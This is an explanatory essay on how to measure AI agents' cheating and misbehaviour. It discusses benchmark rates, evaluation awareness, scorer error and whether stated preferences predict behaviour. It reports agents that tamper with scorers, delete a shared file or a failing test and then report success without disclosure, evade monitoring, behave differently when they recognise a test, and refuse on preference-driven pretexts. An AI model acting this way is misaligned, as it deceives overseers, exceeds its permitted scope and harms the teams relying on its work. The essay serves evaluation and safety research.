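In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. A model's score is its average cheating rate over 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan has scored 20 models. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios span 11 environments, and each variant runs five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect, among other things. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a build cache shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

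| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Nobody seems to have asked these models to predict their own rates in these scenarios. But judging by the self-reports that Blandfort and Pawar collected, most would probably predict a rate near zero. That prediction would be almost right for GPT-6.2 Astra but too low by more than 60 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

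The small differences in the table mean much less. Claude Opus 5.5's 95 percent interval runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, about as wide as 140 independent runs would give. If Gemini 4 Neon's score is similarly noisy, the 3.9-point gap between the two has a standard error of nearly 3 points and could easily be chance. A low cheating rate is also weak evidence about other weaknesses. Google's newest models were among the strongest on a test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

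Asking agents about their cheating afterwards doesn't reliably reveal it. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested models on hacking challenges with explicit limits and counted any forbidden or out-of-scope shortcut as cheating. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the rates over 475 runs per model included 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the two GPT models' rates are hard to distinguish. Most models did not admit wrongdoing. CyberScoop reports that when users challenged them, the models called the rule-breaking wrong less than half the time. A model's initial failure to mention a shortcut is more worrying than its later defense of it, because a model that defends a shortcut may disagree about the rules.

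### Prompts, versions and real use

The rates above are specific to the prompts used. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks with three prompts, which ranged from no warning to a list of prohibited acts and a threat of automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0 percent with no warning to 8.5 percent with the strictest prompt. The warnings also changed how the models cheated: they searched the web less for published solutions and probed the test's infrastructure more. A model's measured cheating rate can therefore differ by a factor of about four depending on a few sentences that a company may or may not include in its prompt.

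Four models cheated more after a warning. This may be a real effect, but 1,518 runs spread over 22 models and three prompts leave only 23 runs for each combination. At a cheating rate of 10 percent, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, so one or two extra cheats could be noise.

A new model version can make a measurement out of date within months. In Gray Swan's tests, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent. A company that kept using the old figure would overestimate how often the new model cheats, but the next version could cheat more.

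Test scenarios can also differ from real use, because researchers choose scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, and most real requests don't. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) instead examined 8,600 real coding sessions. About 2 percent contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2 percent contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. One agent deleted a test that it could not convert to a new format, then reported the conversion as complete.

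With this many sessions, the sampling error is only about 0.15 points. But the figure is an average over the models, users and tasks that happened to be in the data, and agents may do much worse on the small share of tasks that can't be completed honestly. Any harm in real sessions has also already happened by the time anyone studies them.

Building new scenarios from a description doesn't solve the problem either. When Blandfort and Pawar had models act in these scenarios, the models' behavior correlated only .14 on average with their behavior on the original tests. Two tests of "sycophancy" may therefore measure rather different things, and a developer can't assume that either test shows how the model will behave with customers.

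### When a model recognizes the test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognizes, or at least suspects, that it is being tested. Suppose it does so in a share a of runs, misbehaves at rate q₁ in those runs, and misbehaves at rate q₂ in the rest. The measured rate is

aq₁ + (1 − a)q₂

but the rate in ordinary use is closer to q₂. If a model recognizes 90 percent of tests and behaves perfectly in them, a rate of 20 percent in real use will appear as 2 percent. Running the test 10,000 times would only give a more precise version of the wrong number. The upper bound for rare behavior suffers too. If a model misbehaves only when it doesn't suspect a test, and it recognized 900 of 1,000 clean runs, only the other 100 are informative, and the bound is 3 percent instead of 0.3.

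There is strong evidence that models recognize tests, but still only limited evidence about how much this changes their behavior. In peralice's experiments, the effect differed sharply even between Claude Fable 5.2 and its predecessor. Recognizing a test could also make a model behave worse, because a model that takes a scenario for a game may break rules it would respect if it thought real people would suffer. Checking a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test helps, but misses any suspicion it does not write down.

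Training can distort the results even if a model never recognizes that it is being tested. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether developers' training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data. This prevents a model from memorizing the answers, but not from learning what safety tests generally look like.

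Real sessions are the best check on whether invented scenarios are too mild or too recognizable as tests, since nobody staged them. A developer can also take a real session in which an agent faced a temptation, replay it up to that point and sample what the model does next. If the model misbehaves more often there than in invented scenarios, the invented ones probably have at least one of these problems.

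### When the scorer is wrong

A person or another model has to decide whether each run shows the behavior. If the scorer catches a share s of real cases and wrongly flags a share f of innocent runs, the measured rate will be

ps + (1 − p)f

where p is the true rate. With s = .90 and f = .03, a true rate of 50 percent becomes 46.5 percent, a small error for most purposes. A true rate of 1 percent becomes about 3.9 percent, and most of the flagged runs are innocent. A researcher who knows s and f can solve for p, but for rare behavior a small mistake about f ruins the answer.

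Taubenfeld and colleagues checked 100 of their LLM judge's decisions and found no errors. By the 3/n rule, the judge could still be wrong up to about 3 percent of the time. That error rate would hardly affect their finding that most models recommended the impulsive action in more than half of the dilemmas, but if a behavior occurs in only 1 percent of runs, the errors could outnumber the real cases. The results of such checks also depend on who does them, since human raters and LLM judges agreed imperfectly in Contreras's study.

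Having people review every flagged run removes most false alarms but doesn't catch the cases the scorer missed. NIST, the US standards agency, used this kind of review when it searched old test records for cheating, and it warns that its figures show what its tool detected and are not definitive rates for any model. According to Kouremetis, NIST found cheating in 0.3 percent of records from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, while another audit found it in 3.4 percent of successful runs. His own figure was 37.1 percent of successful runs. The three figures come from different models and don't all use the same denominator, so they don't estimate the same quantity, but a gap this large is a good reason to check how thorough each audit was.

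Cheating can also distort evaluations that aren't meant to measure it. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations and cautions that a model may seem to have an ability when it has only exploited the task. When Kouremetis tested models without a warning, they passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating.

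### Stated preferences that predict behavior

Measuring a model's behavior is less necessary if its statements already predict that behavior, and sometimes they do. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, an AISI study, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models to choose which they preferred in pairs drawn from 72 entities, then used these choices to rank the entities. For a subset of 36 entities, this ranking agreed closely with the order the models gave when asked to rank them all at once (correlations of .91 to .92). In separate queries, the models gave advice about donations to the same entities, or answered questions whose correct answers would supposedly earn money for one of the entities.

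| Behavior | How well stated preferences predicted it |
|---|---|
| Choosing which of two entities a user should donate to | .94 to .98 in all five models |
| Dividing $100,000 between 36 entities | .80 to .91 in all five models |
| Refusing to give donation advice | .57 to .83, with more refusals for less-preferred entities |
| Answering reading questions correctly | Positive in two models, negative in one, no clear effect in two |
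| Completing research and hacking tasks with tools | No detectable effect |

The correlations for advice are far higher than those for most self-reports in other studies. One reason is that asking which entity a model prefers is close to asking which one a user should support, so the two questions may draw out nearly the same judgment. The experiment also didn't test whether another model's preferences would have predicted the advice just as well, so it doesn't establish self-knowledge. Asking an assistant for its preferences is still a good way to find out which charities it will recommend.

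Task performance is less directly related to the question, and preferences had little effect on it. In the model with the strongest effect, the correlation between preference and accuracy was .64, but accuracy rose only from 88.9 percent for the least preferred entities to 89.5 percent for the most preferred. A strong correlation can therefore accompany a difference too small for users to notice. The results for tasks with tools are weaker evidence that preferences have no effect, because that part of the study used only ten entities per model and could have missed a small effect.

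Even here, measurement can reveal a preference behind a model's refusals. On the reading questions, when the money would go to an entity it liked less, one model was more likely to refuse on the grounds that answering would be cheating. Any one of these refusals looks like a principled objection, so, as with bias, the preference is visible only across many of them.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a similar gap between preferences and behavior, but leaves open that models might pursue their preferences in settings it did not test. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), agents without a special persona seemed to care more about others and the environment when asked for their preferences than when playing three social dilemma games, where they favored their own payoffs more. Their choices in one game were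 useful for predicting their choices in another.

The size of the gap between statements and behavior also depends on which answers a researcher allows. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) had 24 models choose between pairs of 16 values, such as truthfulness and creativity, and then choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas that put such values in conflict. The researchers ranked the values by each set of choices and correlated the two rankings. In some versions, the models could also answer that two options were equal or that it depends.

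| Answers allowed about values | Answers allowed in dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Two options only | Two options only | Varied widely between models |
| "Equal" and "depends" as well | Two options only | Much higher; Llama 3.1 405B rose from about .2 to .7 |
| "Equal" and "depends" as well | "Equal" and "depends" as well | Near zero or negative for many models |

Letting a model decline to rank two values removes choices it would otherwise make almost arbitrarily, so the remaining choices are more informative. The drop in the last row is weak evidence that models contradict their values, because Mahajan and colleagues excluded noncommittal answers and some models gave almost no other kind in the dilemmas, leaving little to rank.

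This makes the middle row the most encouraging result, but it applies only when a model has to pick a side, as an agent may have to do in the middle of a task. A developer should therefore measure behavior while giving the model the same freedom to hedge that it will have in use. Reminding a model of its values does not close the gap. Putting a model's stated ranking in its system prompt often made its choices match that ranking less well, and consistently did so with Claude models.

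### An order of work

A developer should measure the behavior directly wherever that is practical, starting with the situations that matter most. Predictions take less work than measurement and can help find those situations. The best basis for a prediction is the measured behavior of other models, and where there is none, the generic-agent question is a reasonable substitute. The developer then runs the actual model in the situations that look risky, and in a random sample of the rest in case the predictions missed something.

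The results need weighting by how common each situation is. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 20 percent of conversations with a customer who demands an exception, and in 0.1 percent of all others. If such customers make up 1 percent of the total, the overall rate is

0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.003

or about 0.3 percent. A test that covered only the difficult customers would report 20 percent and greatly overstate how many violations to expect.

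Some situations, such as a project that takes an agent several weeks, are too expensive or too dangerous to stage. The developer can then rely only on similar models and the generic-agent question, and should trust them more to predict where a behavior is likely than how often it will occur. On Blandfort and Pawar's reward hacking test, other models' average behavior correlated .89 with the target model's across exam subjects. But overall cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests differ enormously between models, and even Claude Opus 5's rate would have been a poor predictor of Claude Opus 5.5's.

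A self-report is most useful as a hypothesis that is specific enough for a test to disprove. If a model reports that it would never issue a refund above its limit, the developer can write scenarios in which a customer pushes for one. A single violation disproves the claim, and 300 varied runs without one suggest a violation rate below about 1 percent in similar situations. If the model reports that it is more likely to give in to an angry customer than to a polite one, the developer can test both cases to see whether that is true, regardless of how the model arrived at its answer.

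After each new version or major change to the prompt, the developer must repeat the measurement on the same scenarios, plus some new ones in case the model has been trained on the old ones. Small changes take many runs to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in a rate from 10 to 5 percent, a developer needs about 430 independent runs of each version.
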